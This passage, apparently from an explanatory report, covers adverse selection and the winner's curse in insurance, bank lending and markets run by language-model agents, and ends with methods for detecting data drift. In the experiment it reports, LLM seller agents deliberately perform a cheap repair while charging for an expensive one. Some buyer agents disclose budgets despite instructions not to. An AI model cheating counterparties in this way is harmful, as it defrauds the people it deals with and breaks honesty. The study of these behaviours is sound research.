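If the market settles at all, insurers sell two policies. High-risk customers pay $1,500 for full cover. Low-risk customers pay a fair price for their own risk, but insurers limit their cover to an amount too small to attract high-risk customers. With these figures, that is about $2,400 of cover for $122. Low-risk customers would happily pay $500 for full cover, but an insurer offering that price would have to sell to everyone. Low-risk customers are worse off because high-risk customers are in the market, and the high-risk customers gain nothing from this.

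Sometimes the market has no equilibrium. If only 5% of customers are high-risk, both groups prefer a shared policy with $8,000 of cover for $450 to the separate policies, and the shared policy still makes a small profit. It would therefore replace the separate policies until another insurer attracted its low-risk customers. *Characterization, Existence, and Pareto Optimality in Insurance Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko, 2018) found that an equilibrium always exists if insurers and customers can choose what information to disclose.

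A rival can take an insurer's best customers by offering different policy terms, even without better data. A pricing program that compares premiums but ignores differences in cover could easily miss this.

### The spiral at Harvard

Cutler and Reber (1998), in *Paying for Health Insurance*, documented a complete spiral among employees of Harvard University. The employees could choose between a generous health plan, which offered a wide choice of doctors, and several cheaper, more restrictive plans. Harvard paid most of the difference in price until 1995, when it began contributing the same amount to every plan. For a single employee on a mid-level salary, the annual price of the generous plan rose from $555 to $1,152, while the others rose by an average of $144.

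Two unions, representing about 3,000 of Harvard's roughly 10,000 full-time employees, did not accept the change until 1996, so their members served as a comparison group. Among employees who faced the new prices, the share in the generous plan fell by four percentage points in the first year. Among the union members it hardly changed, so a general loss of popularity does not explain the drop.

The people who left averaged 46 years old, four years younger than those who stayed. Harvard knew its employees' ages but did not charge by age, so the effect was the same as if it had not known them. The plan lost money in 1995, and its insurer, Blue Cross/Blue Shield, raised the premium by about 16% after inflation. A family now paid about $2,000 a year more for the generous plan than for a cheaper one, compared with $500 in 1994. More people left. The insurer's records show that they had cost 20%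 less than the average member, while those who stayed had cost 11% more than average. The plan's share of employees fell from about 20% in 1994 to 8% in 1996. The plan lost money again, and Harvard and the insurer discontinued it.

Cutler and Reber point out that an insurer that knows how customers will respond can move straight to the new break-even price, if there is one. An insurer that bases each year's price on the previous year's members reaches it in steps and loses money at each step. The 1996 version of their paper, *Paying for Health Insurance*, estimated that selection made the long-run response to the price change three times the short-run response.

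The same insurer cut the premium of its cheaper plan, BayState, in 1995 to compete under the new system. BayState's costs did not fall, so it lost money too. When the insurer raised the premium by 16% the next year, two-thirds of the members left. Those who left had used 23% fewer services than the average member. The first loss came from pricing too low, and adverse selection began when the insurer tried to correct the price.

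Harvard's employees remained insured. Three of the remaining plans added an option to see outside doctors, which 7% of members chose in 1997. Cutler and Reber put the cost of selection at 2% to 4% of Harvard's previous spending on health insurance. Stronger competition cut premiums by 5% to 8%, so Harvard gained overall, but most of that gain came out of insurers' profits.

They recommend risk adjustment, which means paying plans more for members who are likely to be expensive. In the earlier example, a regulator could collect $200 from insurers for each low-cost customer and pay them $800 for each high-cost one. Every customer would then cost an insurer $700, and the rival would lose $150 on each policy it sold for $550.

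Even when everyone must buy insurance, insurers cut prices to attract low-risk customers, who are price-sensitive, and fewer insurers survive as a result, according to *Adverse Selection and (un)Natural Monopoly in Insurance Markets* (Kong, Layton and Shepard, 2023).

### Price-comparison websites

On a price-comparison website, a customer enters their details once and sees quotes from dozens of insurers. The lowest price tends to win, as in the construction firms' auctions, so the winner is likely to be the insurer that most underestimated what the customer would cost.

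*Winner's Curse* (2009), by the GIRO Working Party of British actuaries, simulated identical insurers that all aimed for a loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) of 70%. The insurers' quotes had random errors with a standard deviation of 10%. A single insurer achieved 70%, but the average loss ratio was 74% with two insurers and 83% with ten.

An insurer may have allowed for the winner's curse without realising it. If it has always had four competitors, its past claims reflect the curse, and it will have raised its prices until it met its target. That adjustment becomes outdated when the number of competitors changes. Under the same assumptions, going from five insurers to ten raises the loss ratio from 70% to about 73%, even if no insurer changes its pricing and customers make the same claims as before.

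The actuaries also ran their model on real quotes. In household insurance, the loss ratio rose from 60% with one insurer to 97% with 39. In motor insurance, it rose from 90% with one insurer to 123% with 51. They assumed that customers always took the cheapest quote, and they had no data on the resulting claims. The increases probably overstate the winner's curse, because insurers also quote different prices for other reasons, such as lower running costs or a willingness to accept less profit. As competitors were added, one insurer kept a good loss ratio, while another's deteriorated quickly.

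Pricing rules for price comparison websites often deteriorate within weeks, according to Treetanthiploet, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Insurance pricing on price comparison websites via Reinforcement Learning*. British insurers don't see what the market charged until weeks after they give a quote, and some change their prices several times in one week. Customers may accept fewer than 2% of quotes even for a successful product, so an insurer has few sales to learn from.

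The researchers, who include staff of the insurer esure, designed an automated pricing agent that adapts faster. Like the house-pricing software described earlier, it multiplies the chance of acceptance by a profit estimate that isn't adjusted for what acceptance reveals. The researchers also used the insurer's own estimates to measure profit in the tests, so an agent could do well while attracting customers who cost more than estimated.

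Comparison websites earn a fixed amount per sale, according to Willis Towers Watson (2018), so they benefit when customers switch insurers. Each time a customer shops around, the insurers enter a new auction. Insurers can choose not to take part. Norwich Union Direct, for example, stopped using comparison websites in September 2008, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Survey Calls Aggregators Major Presence in U.K. Auto Insurance Market*.

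### What a loss ratio leaves open

An insurer's loss ratio can rise without a selection problem. In the earlier example, it went from 100% to 119% after half of the cheaper customers left, but a 19% rise in the cost of claims would have had the same effect without anyone leaving. An insurer can distinguish the two by comparing similar customers from one year to the next, because claims inflation raises the cost of each type of customer, while selection changes how many there are of each type. Introductory discounts also raise the loss ratio, because they reduce premiums, but advertising doesn't, because it counts as an expense rather than a claim.

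Two cases in the actuaries' report show that losses from underpricing can have overlapping causes. Hastings Direct, a large British motor insurer, cancelled about 4,500 policies in 2008 because a software error had made them far too cheap. The low prices presumably attracted customers, but the loss began with the error rather than an outdated model. The Australian insurer HIH charged very little for public liability insurance to gain market share, and continued after competitors had raised their prices or withdrawn. It eventually collapsed. The GIRO Working Party calls this an extreme example of the winner's curse, but also reports that HIH needed the premiums to pay for earlier losses. HIH therefore had a reason to sell policies too cheaply even if it knew what they would cost.

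Other insurers besides HIH had such a motive. According to the actuaries, Scott Harrington and Patricia Danzon studied the price cutting of the early 1980s in American liability insurance and concluded that insurers with little of their own money at stake contributed more to it than insurers with poor forecasts did. Their evidence on forecasts is limited, though, because they used inexperience in the market as a sign of poor information.

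### Borrowers whom other banks have turned down

A bank can test applicants and reject those who seem unlikely to repay, but rejected applicants can apply to another bank. *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990) showed that this makes lending riskier as the number of banks grows. If different banks' tests misjudge different applicants, a bad borrower who applies to enough banks will probably pass one of the tests.

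Shaffer (1997), in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, derived formulas for the effect. Suppose each test classifies a borrower correctly with probability p, whether the borrower is good or bad, and applicants keep trying until a bank accepts them or all n banks have refused. Then

share of good borrowers who get a loan = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

share of bad borrowers who get a loan = 1 − pⁿ

In one of Shaffer's examples, the tests are 90% accurate and banks charge 10% interest. Good borrowers, who make up 80% of applicants, repay everything, and bad borrowers repay half of what they owe.

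| Banks | Good borrowers who get a loan | Bad borrowers who get a loan | Loan losses | Profit per $100 lent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 1.4% | $8.51 |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | 2.3% | $7.48 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 41% | 4.6% | $4.89 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 88% | 9.0% | $0.10 |

The figures assume that the tests are equally accurate in every row, that all banks charge the same rate, and that applicants choose between them at random. Broecker found that a bank in this position always has a reason to undercut the others, because this improves the quality of its borrowers. With two banks, each loses 2.3% of what it lends. If one charges slightly less and everyone tries it first, its losses fall to 1.4%. The other bank sees only the applicants its rival has rejected, and its losses rise to 10%. If the cheaper bank then improves its test from 90% to 99% accuracy, the other bank's losses rise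 to 37%, although its own model hasn't changed.

Gorton and He (2005), in *Bank Credit Cycles*, argue that a bank creates a winner's curse for its rivals when it collects more information about borrowers. They argue that banks' reactions to one another can then produce periodic credit shortages that affect the whole economy.

One remedy is for all banks to use the same credit score, so that an applicant who fails at one bank fails at all of them. In Shaffer's example with 20 banks, a shared score that is right only 53.5% of the time is as profitable as separate tests that are right 90% of the time. But if the shared score becomes outdated, all the banks make the same mistakes at once.

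Shaffer used data on all American commercial banks from 1986 to 1995 to test the theory that new banks attract people whom established banks have rejected. New banks wrote off fewer loans than average in their first year, but about twice as many as mature banks in years three to six. Inexperience could also explain the higher write-offs, but Shaffer thinks this unlikely because regulators require new banks to have experienced staff in key positions. A bank's age, its size and the date together explained less than 0.2% of the variation in write-offs, so age alone is a poor guide to a particular bank's write-offs.

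Among nearly 3,000 mature banks in 1990, write-offs were higher in cities with more banks. The effect was clear for commercial loans but not for consumer loans. This fits the theory, because consumer lenders already shared credit bureau data. However, Shaffer notes that the credit card market is also much larger than a single city. The overall pattern could also have other explanations, such as looser lending standards where competition is strong.

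Shaffer's data end in 1995, so they can't show how automated credit models performed when interest rates rose after 2021. But the formulas show why a worse mix of borrowers would increase losses more in a crowded market. If the share of good borrowers fell from 80% to 60%, perhaps because those who could wait stopped applying, losses would rise from 1.4% to 3.4% with a single bank and from 4.6% to 10.7% with five. A single bank would lose more only because more of its applicants would be bad borrowers, but with five banks, each bad borrower would also have five chances to pass a test.

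### When selection is weak or favourable

People who buy insurance are sometimes better risks than people who don't. Someone cautious may buy more insurance and drive more carefully, while someone overconfident may do neither. Economists call this advantageous selection. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on whether insurers could help regulate advanced AI, points out that this undermines a standard argument for compulsory insurance, because if advantageous selection is common, forcing everyone to buy may simply transfer money from cautious people to overconfident ones. The paper cites work by David Cutler, Amy Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry, who attribute the pattern to differences in people's preferences.

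The Harvard data also show that, among employees of the same age, those with higher salaries were more likely to choose the generous plan, so risk alone did not determine people's choices. That plan's share of employees had been steady at about 20% for three years before the reform, even though its members were older than those of the other plans. Harvard's subsidy had kept the price difference small enough for younger employees to stay. Selection can therefore exist for years without causing a spiral, until the price customers pay changes.

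Advantageous selection gives an insurer some protection, but it mainly concerns who buys insurance at all. An insurer with an outdated model has to worry about who buys from it instead of from a rival. In the earlier example, suppose that half of the high-cost customers are too careless to buy insurance. The average cost falls to $611, and at a price of $700 the insurer makes $89 per customer. If a rival then takes half of the cheaper customers, the average cost returns to $700, and the insurer breaks even instead of losing $133 per customer. If competition had already brought its price down to $611, it would lose $89 per customer.

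## Language-model agents that bid, buy and sell

A language-model agent runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to write text from enormous amounts of it. The agent usually estimates what something is worth from its training and from what it reads during the task, and it can then bid, haggle or pay. An insurer's pricing program instead calculates premiums with a formula that staff fitted to past claims, and the insurer may wait months for enough new claims to refit it. The agent can look up a current price in seconds, but it can also rely on an old price without any sign that the price is old.

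### Where the old prices come from

Developers train a language model on text collected up to a date called the training cut-off. They release the model some months later, and people may keep using it for a year or more. Suppose a certain used laptop sold for $500 at the cut-off and sells for $400 now. An agent that makes offers from memory will overpay, and owners will be glad to sell to it. Like the house buyer with an outdated model, an agent that deals in many products will buy mostly those that have become cheaper since the cut-off.

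A training cut-off is easier to exploit than most other kinds of staleness. Developers often publish the date, so anyone can look for goods that have lost value since. Agents that run on the same model also have the same outdated knowledge, so a seller who finds a product that one agent overvalues can offer it to all of them.

Searching the web helps an agent only if the pages it finds are recent. A search can return a two-year-old review as readily as this morning's listing, and many pages carry no date. The other party may also supply the page. A seller who sends the agent a link to an outdated price list is manipulating the agent as well as choosing which of its offers to accept.

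A price can also go out of date during a long task. An agent might check a price, compare suppliers, negotiate, and commit a day later. If price changes are independent from one hour to the next, the typical error grows with the square root of the delay, so a price that typically moves 1% in an hour moves about 3% in nine hours. In the earlier house example, the agent went from a small profit to a loss when the noise in its estimates rose from 5% to 8%. If prices typically moved 1% in an hour, an agent with the same figures would reach 8% about 39 hours after its last price check.

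Long tasks also produce more text than a model can consider at once, so the agent has to keep notes. A month-old note that a supplier charges $15 looks as reliable as a new one unless the agent recorded the date.

### Markets that change during the task

Few experiments measure what these kinds of staleness cost. *Business Arena* (2026), which proposes a simulated marketplace for testing agents, points out that even long tests have mostly used settings where "the world does not change while the agent acts".

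One test that included a market change had encouraging results. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) compared an LLM bidder with a simple learning program in a simulated market where participants sell electricity to one another. The learning program mostly repeats whichever price has earned the most so far and occasionally tries another. Once trained, the program did about as well as the LLM bidder. The researchers then changed the market without retraining either bidder. The LLM bidder's results stayed much the same because it read a description of the new conditions and immediately bid in the new price range. The learning program had to find profitable prices again by trial and error.

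The LLM bidder had this advantage because it received an up-to-date description of the market. The test shows that a model can use current information, which is easier than noticing that its information is outdated.

An agent with fresh data can still be out of date if its method stays fixed. *EvolveTrade* (2026) tested a trading agent based on GPT-5-mini in three separate months with very different market conditions. The agent wrote its own code to analyse the market, but on at least 90% of days in every period it calculated the same five measures, such as volatility and the return over the previous 20 days. It never calculated some standard measures, including value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose. The paper attributes this to fixed instructions from the operator, which the agent followed whether or not they suited the market. When the researchers let an agent revise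 its instructions from experience, it began to use the neglected measures.

Models can also adapt to the other traders. *Machine Spirits* (2026) placed either GPT-5 Mini or Gemini-3-Flash in a simulated market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a smaller model that tends to follow trends and create price bubbles. Both larger models began by estimating the asset's underlying value, then switched to following the trend. Following the trend is a sensible way to predict the next day's price when most other traders are doing the same, but an agent that stops estimating the underlying value loses its best warning that traders are overpaying.

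Other simulations suggest that agents often fail to use information they already have. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 16 models run online shops for a simulated year with promotions and market events. In 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, the models showed no clear sign of negotiating lower prices as the year went on. *RetailBench* (2026), a shop simulation with news events and late deliveries, lists incomplete evidence gathering as one of the agents' three recurring failures. Neither result involves adverse selection, but an agent that doesn't check its own records is unlikely to notice that customers have begun to exploit its prices.

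### The winner's curse in auctions

The clearest evidence that language models neglect selection comes from simulated auctions. Shah, Zhu and colleagues tested five models, each bidding against copies of itself, in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, last revised September 2026). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the small open model Llama-3-8B date from 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash from February 2025, and GPT-5-mini from August 2025. Only GPT-5-mini reasons at length before it answers.

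In the common-value auctions, the item had the same value to every bidder, between $20 and $29. Each bidder received a private estimate that could be up to $20 too high or too low. Bidders were instructed to place the bid that maximised expected profit, and they could bid only once. The winner paid its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction.

The researchers report the winners' profits for GPT-4o alone:

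| Bidders | First-price: average profit | First-price: wins that made money | Second-price: average profit | Second-price: wins that made money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −$2.54 | 24% | $1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −$4.40 | 6% | $0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −$5.46 | 4% | −$2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −$5.55 | 0% | −$2.83 | 12% |

The losses grew with the number of bidders, as they do among people. The earlier formula for the largest of several errors suggests why: the highest private estimate is on average $12 too high with four bidders and $15 too high with seven. GPT-4o's average loss in first-price auctions also rose by almost exactly $3. If the bidder with the highest estimate usually won, GPT-4o must have bid about $9 below its estimate however many rivals it had. So it allowed for error, but it didn't increase that allowance when more bidders made the highest estimate's average error larger.

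With seven bidders, the average winning bid must have been about $30 if the items were worth the expected $24.50 on average. No item could be worth more than $29. A bidder that knew the range of values could have avoided every loss by bidding no more than $20.

The winner's curse is weaker in second-price auctions because the price depends on the second-highest estimate, which is less exaggerated than the highest. With four bidders, the second-highest estimate is only $4 too high on average. GPT-4o therefore made money against three rivals, even though the same kind of selection occurred.

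All five models bid further from the theoretical benchmark in first-price common-value auctions than in second-price ones. For four of the models, the average deviation was 54% to 60% in first-price auctions and 27% to 41% in second-price auctions. For GPT-5-mini, it was 30% and 15%. These figures include bids that were too low as well as too high, so they don't measure how much money the other models lost. They are also based on about 30 bids per model in each format, except for GPT-4o.

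GPT-5-mini's results are the most useful guide to newer models. When each bidder had its own private value, so that winning revealed nothing about the item's worth, GPT-5-mini's sealed bids were within 1.4% of the benchmark on average. Its reasoning almost eliminated errors in these auctions but only halved them in common-value auctions. Current models are much stronger and may well avoid losses as large as GPT-4o's, but these results give no reason to assume that the winner's curse disappears once a model can do the arithmetic of bidding. Testing current models would be cheap, since all the GPT-4o experiments together cost less than $400.

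GPT-4o did not improve with practice. In 15 rounds of private-value auctions with a full record of earlier bids and profits, its average deviation in first-price auctions was 25.2% in both the first five rounds and the last five. The test did not include common-value auctions, where the feedback would have included losses.

A similar curse appears when AI agents bid for work. In *Agora* (2026), a system allocates tasks to the agents that express the most confidence, so overconfident agents win too often. On a set of maths problems with pictures, the system did 4% worse than a single model working alone. After the researchers calibrated the bids, adjusting stated confidence to match how often an agent is right, the system did 2% better than the single model. This is closer to the optimizer's curse than to adverse selection, because the agents weren't choosing among somebody else's offers.

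Some bidding losses have a simpler cause. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) gave small reasoning models a private value and a list of possible bids, with the chance of winning for each. The models only had to multiply each chance by the profit from winning with that bid, then choose the bid with the largest result. Most of their losses arose after they had worked out what the best option was worth, so the main fault was in how they turned the answer into a bid. Correcting this would not protect them in a common-value auction, where an agent that did the multiplication perfectly would still bid like the fully cursed buyer described earlier.

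### Sellers who know more than the buyer

A car owner usually has to trust the garage about which repair the car needs. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tests a similar market, with copies of GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, as both buyers and sellers. Each of four buyers was equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and only the sellers could tell which. A cheap repair cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive repair cost 6 and fixed both. A buyer gained 10 if the repair worked, minus the price, and could earn 1.6 by staying out of the market.

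With only one round and no rules against cheating, hardly any buyers took part unless the sellers were told to maximise the two sides' combined earnings. The buyers were right to stay away, because sellers with no stated goal, and those told to maximise their own income, always intended to do the cheap repair and charge for the expensive one.

When the game lasted 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices and almost all buyers took part from the fourth round on. The self-interested sellers still nearly always planned to do the cheap repair on big problems. A buyer who receives only cheap repairs gains 5 on average before paying, so they should stay out at any price above 3.4. Yet in markets where buyers could recognise individual sellers, the four buyers earned about 55 in total, compared with the 102 they would have earned by never buying.

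In markets with self-interested sellers, buyers did worse when they could recognise sellers, even though this could have helped them punish dishonest ones. When sellers had no stated goal, being able to recognise them raised buyers' total income from 103 to 184. In the one-round game, the only rule that reliably protected buyers was liability, which required sellers to solve the problem.

The buyers' mistake is easiest to see in markets where sellers had to do whichever repair they charged for. Sellers with no stated goal asked for an average of about 4 for the cheap repair and 7 for the expensive one. Every buyer accepted, even though the sellers made a profit of 2 on the cheap repair and only 1 on the expensive one, and so had a reason to do the cheap one every time. Self-interested sellers charged about 5 and 9, which gave them the same profit on both repairs and no financial reason to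 cheat, but no buyer accepted. The buyers were choosing low prices without considering the incentives those prices gave the seller. The self-interested sellers intended to cheat anyway, so the buyers avoided a bad deal, but only because the prices were high.

Strictly, this is moral hazard rather than adverse selection, because the sellers chose how to act after a buyer had committed, not which buyers to serve. But the buyers made a similar error to the bidders in the company game, who also ignored how the other side would use its knowledge.

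*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated something closer to Akerlof's car market. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. A single fraudster controlled some of the sellers through false identities and advertised poor-quality cars as better ones. If an identity lost its reputation, the fraudster replaced it. The buyers were GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, all much newer than most of the models in the auction tests.

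The buyers avoided most of the fraud. When three of the twelve sellers were dishonest, those three took less than 5% of the revenue, and when nine were dishonest, they took 10% to 17%. As fraud increased, buyers turned down more cars, and purchases fell from about ten a round to six. Honest sellers kept almost perfect ratings while the ratings of dishonest sellers fell to 40% or 50%, but the buyers did not use this difference consistently.

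Even a small share of fraudulent purchases can wipe out a buyer's gains. In this market, a car in mint condition was worth $50,000 and a poor one $5,000. A buyer who pays $42,500 for a supposedly mint car gains $7,500 if the description is true and loses $37,500 if the car is poor, so one fraud cancels the gains from five good purchases. Gemini buyers facing six false sellers lost heavily as a group. The researchers then told the buyers to compare the price, description and reputation before deciding, and to review their past purchases. This cut the false sellers' share of revenue by about 30% and brought the buyers close to breaking even. But the researchers ran each setting only three times, and the fraudster's cars were all poor, which makes the pattern easier to learn than in a market where sellers hide occasional faults.

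### Learning from other traders' prices

An agent with old information can partly protect itself by watching what others do. If someone who normally sells a share suddenly wants to buy it, a careful trader asks what that person has heard. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can make such inferences in prediction markets. Three traders each received private information about a yes-or-no question and traded with an automated market maker that used Hanson's scoring rule. No trader had enough information to work out the answer alone, but the three together did.

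In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets with eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the two easier kinds of market, the median final price of the correct answer was close to $1, so the traders had learned almost everything from one another. The median was 73 cents in the third kind and 50 cents, no better than a coin toss, in the hardest. The hardest kind was based on the "dirty faces" puzzle, in which people can see every face but their own and have to work out from the others' behavior whether theirs is dirty. Each has to reason about what the others think that others know. Most people in comparable experiments also fail at about this point.

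Galanis repeated the experiment in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier kinds of market but not in the hardest, where they were confidently wrong less often but left the price near 50 cents more often. A price near 50 cents is no more informative, but a trader that recognises that it doesn't know the answer has less to lose to a better-informed one. Telling the earlier models what had worked in previous markets produced no detectable improvement.

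More capable traders earned more, and each trader earned less when the others were more capable. A trading agent can therefore become less profitable as its rivals upgrade, even if its own model and data are as good as before.

### Running a shop with real money

In 2025, Anthropic let a language model run a small shop for its own staff in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month and used Claude Sonnet 3.7. The agent could search the web, contact suppliers, set prices and chat with customers. When employees began asking for tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost and sold some at a loss. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought many metal cubes to resell for less than it had paid.

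This was mainly a pricing error, because the shop would have lost money on cubes priced below cost even if the orders it filled had been chosen at random. Adverse selection probably added to the losses. Staff proposed the products and could compare each quote with prices online, so they had reason to order only the underpriced items. The shop also lost money through weak bargaining, as employees talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free goods. When one employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

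The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It went much better, and weeks with a loss became rare. The agent could now see what it had paid for everything in stock. Its new instructions also required it to research a requested product's price and delivery time before making an offer, which directly addresses the problem of outdated information. Anthropic considers these required checks one of the most effective changes, but it introduced new models and tools during the same phase, so it can't say how much the checks contributed.

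Customers still found weaknesses. An engineer asked the agent to agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. A second agent, appointed by Anthropic as the shop's chief executive, welcomed the idea and suggested 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, the middle of a supplier's range of 50 to 80 cents. The shop would pay the customer the difference if the price rose above 65 cents and collect it if the price fell below. At 80 cents, the shop would have owed $60. The terms were symmetrical, but the customer had chosen the product and the date, and may have known more about onions than either agent. The plan ended when another employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts.

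Other employees tried to buy gold bars for less than the market price. Gold is worth almost the same to every buyer, and anyone can look up its price, so a shop that quotes an old price should expect customers only when that price is too low.

The chief executive agent was supposed to make the shop more disciplined, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Anthropic points out that it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. A second copy of a model is unlikely to catch a wrong price that both copies learned in training.

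### When the other agent is the better bargainer

In Anthropic's Project Deal, a market for employees' belongings, 69 agents all using Claude Opus 4.5 made 186 deals, and the owners then exchanged the goods. Anthropic ran the market three more times without carrying out the deals. In two of those runs, it randomly assigned some people agents that used the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

The $2.68 advantage of Opus sellers mentioned earlier is an estimate from all four runs. As buyers, Opus agents paid $2.45 less than Haiku agents for the same item. These differences are substantial because the median price was only $12. Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set.

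As with the folding bike described earlier, this gap came from bargaining ability, not hidden information. Anthropic used each person's single interview to instruct their agent in every run, so the Opus and Haiku sellers had the same items and the same facts about them. A few of the differences may reflect better judgment of what an item would fetch, but even then the weaker agent lost because it misjudged the market, and the other side had no private knowledge. For a lab-grown ruby, Opus asked $60 and let interested buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and accepted $35.

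A stronger model may close a bargaining gap, but better bargaining doesn't correct an outdated price estimate. If a laptop's value has fallen from $500 to $400, an agent still using the old figure might negotiate a seller down to $450 and overpay by $50.

Another mistake in Project Deal had neither cause. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one they already owned. The interviews had lasted less than ten minutes, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The seller did not know about the first snowboard, so it could not have exploited the gap in the agent's knowledge.

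Bargaining gaps can be much larger between older models. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate over real electronic devices, vehicles and houses. GPT-3.5 received 14% less when selling to the stronger DeepSeek-R1 than DeepSeek-R1 received when selling to a copy of itself. Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than strong ones.

Some buyers paid more than the advertised price. Their users had given them a budget above that price, and they revealed it to the seller despite instructions not to do so unless necessary. This too was a bargaining failure, because the seller learned what the buyer could afford, not what the product was worth. The stronger models in the test, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and o3, never overpaid in this way, and newer ones probably don't either. Weaker models also exceeded their budgets. The worst, Qwen2.5-7B, did so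 in about 12% of cases.

The people in Project Deal did not notice when they had the weaker agent. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

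Losses from adverse selection are just as easy to miss. Someone whose agent pays $450 for a $400 laptop gets a working laptop for less than the agent estimated it was worth. The buyer doesn't see the price a better negotiator would have paid, or the offers that other sellers rejected because they knew their laptops were worth more. A company that relies on user complaints to find bad deals may therefore take a very long time to notice them.

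## Detecting that the world has moved away from the model

An agent with an outdated model will eventually see its losses in its accounts. To find out sooner, it has to use data that arrive earlier, such as the features of the houses owners ask it to value and the owners' answers to its offers. How much these data help depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of change

| What changes | Example | Earliest sign |
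|---|---|---|
| The cases the agent meets | More enquiries come from owners of lakeside cabins | The features of the houses, on the same day |
| The relation between features and value | Three-bedroom houses sell for less than they did in June | Owners' answers, if the owners have noticed; otherwise resale prices |
| Which counterparties accept | Owners will no longer accept much of a discount | The acceptance rate, within days; its effect on profit, only after resale |

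The first two are the covariate shift and concept drift described earlier. Researchers also call them virtual drift and real drift, according to the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023).

An alarm that doesn't distinguish a change in the cases from a change in the relation between cases and outcomes can waste money. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) simulated data streams in which one or the other changed halfway through. When the relation changed sharply, retraining the model raised its accuracy from 60% to 86%. When only the cases changed, retraining used 2,000 newly checked outcomes and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. A company that buys houses would have to resell 2,000 of them to get that many outcomes.

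### What features cannot reveal

The probability of meeting a house with certain features and a certain value is a product of two terms:

P(features and value) = P(features) × P(value, given the features)

A monitor that reads only features can detect changes only in the first term. If only the second term changes, its data has the same distribution as before, so the monitor is exactly as likely to raise an alarm as if nothing had happened. A better algorithm can't fix this, because the features contain no information about the change.

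*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) demonstrates the problem with 1.37 million loans made over 11 years. Four common monitors, which track applicants' features and the credit model's scores, responded clearly when Solozobov altered the features. When he changed only which borrowers repaid, every monitor's reading stayed exactly the same. None of the monitors used repayment data, so they could not detect this change. Lenders rely on such monitors because repayment data take so long to arrive. Solozobov puts the wait at 12 to 36 months for consumer loans and 30 to 180 days for card fraud.

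A change in the relation often comes with some change in the cases, which a monitor can detect. A monitor that checks often enough may also be able to follow a gradual change, because, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out, features can look the same at the beginning and end of a change but different in between. Neither kind of detection is guaranteed. In a simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the share of a classifier's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, and no monitor of its 22 input features gave a reliable warning.

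An agent that makes offers can also learn from owners' answers, which depend on what their houses are worth. In the earlier house example, a 3-point fall in values raises the acceptance rate from 50% to 73%, even if the model's data on the houses hasn't changed. The agent therefore gets a warning from the same owner knowledge that causes its selection losses. If the owners haven't noticed the fall either, they answer as before, the agent gets no warning, and its mistake is then an ordinary forecasting error.

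### Comparing two samples

The oldest approach is to compare a sample of recent cases with a sample from when the model was built. For a single numerical feature, such as floor area, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test computes

Z = largest gap, at any value x, between the share of old cases below x and the share of new cases below x

Suppose 40% of last year's enquiries and 55% of this month's were about houses under 1,500 square feet, and the gap is no larger at any other size cutoff. Z is then 0.15. With about 165 enquiries in each sample, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

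A model with many features needs many such tests, which makes false alarms likely. If 22 independent features are each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 68%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Detecting the gap of 0.15 would then take about 300 houses in each sample.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting that new images differ from old ones. Images have far too many features to test one at a time, and the best method ran both sets through an existing classifier and compared its outputs. It detected 47% of simulated changes with 100 new images and 79% with 10,000. It also flagged harmless changes. One test found a difference between the training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because people had drawn the sixes slightly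 differently.

One proposed way to tell harmful changes from harmless ones is to find the new cases that look least like the old ones and check the model's answers on those. A house-buying company could send appraisers to a few dozen of its most unfamiliar houses instead of waiting for hundreds of resales.

Two-sample tests are designed for a single comparison. A company that tests at the 5% level every week for a year has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming it uses fresh data each time. If it sets a stricter level to allow for this, it will take longer to notice real changes.

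### Betting that something has changed

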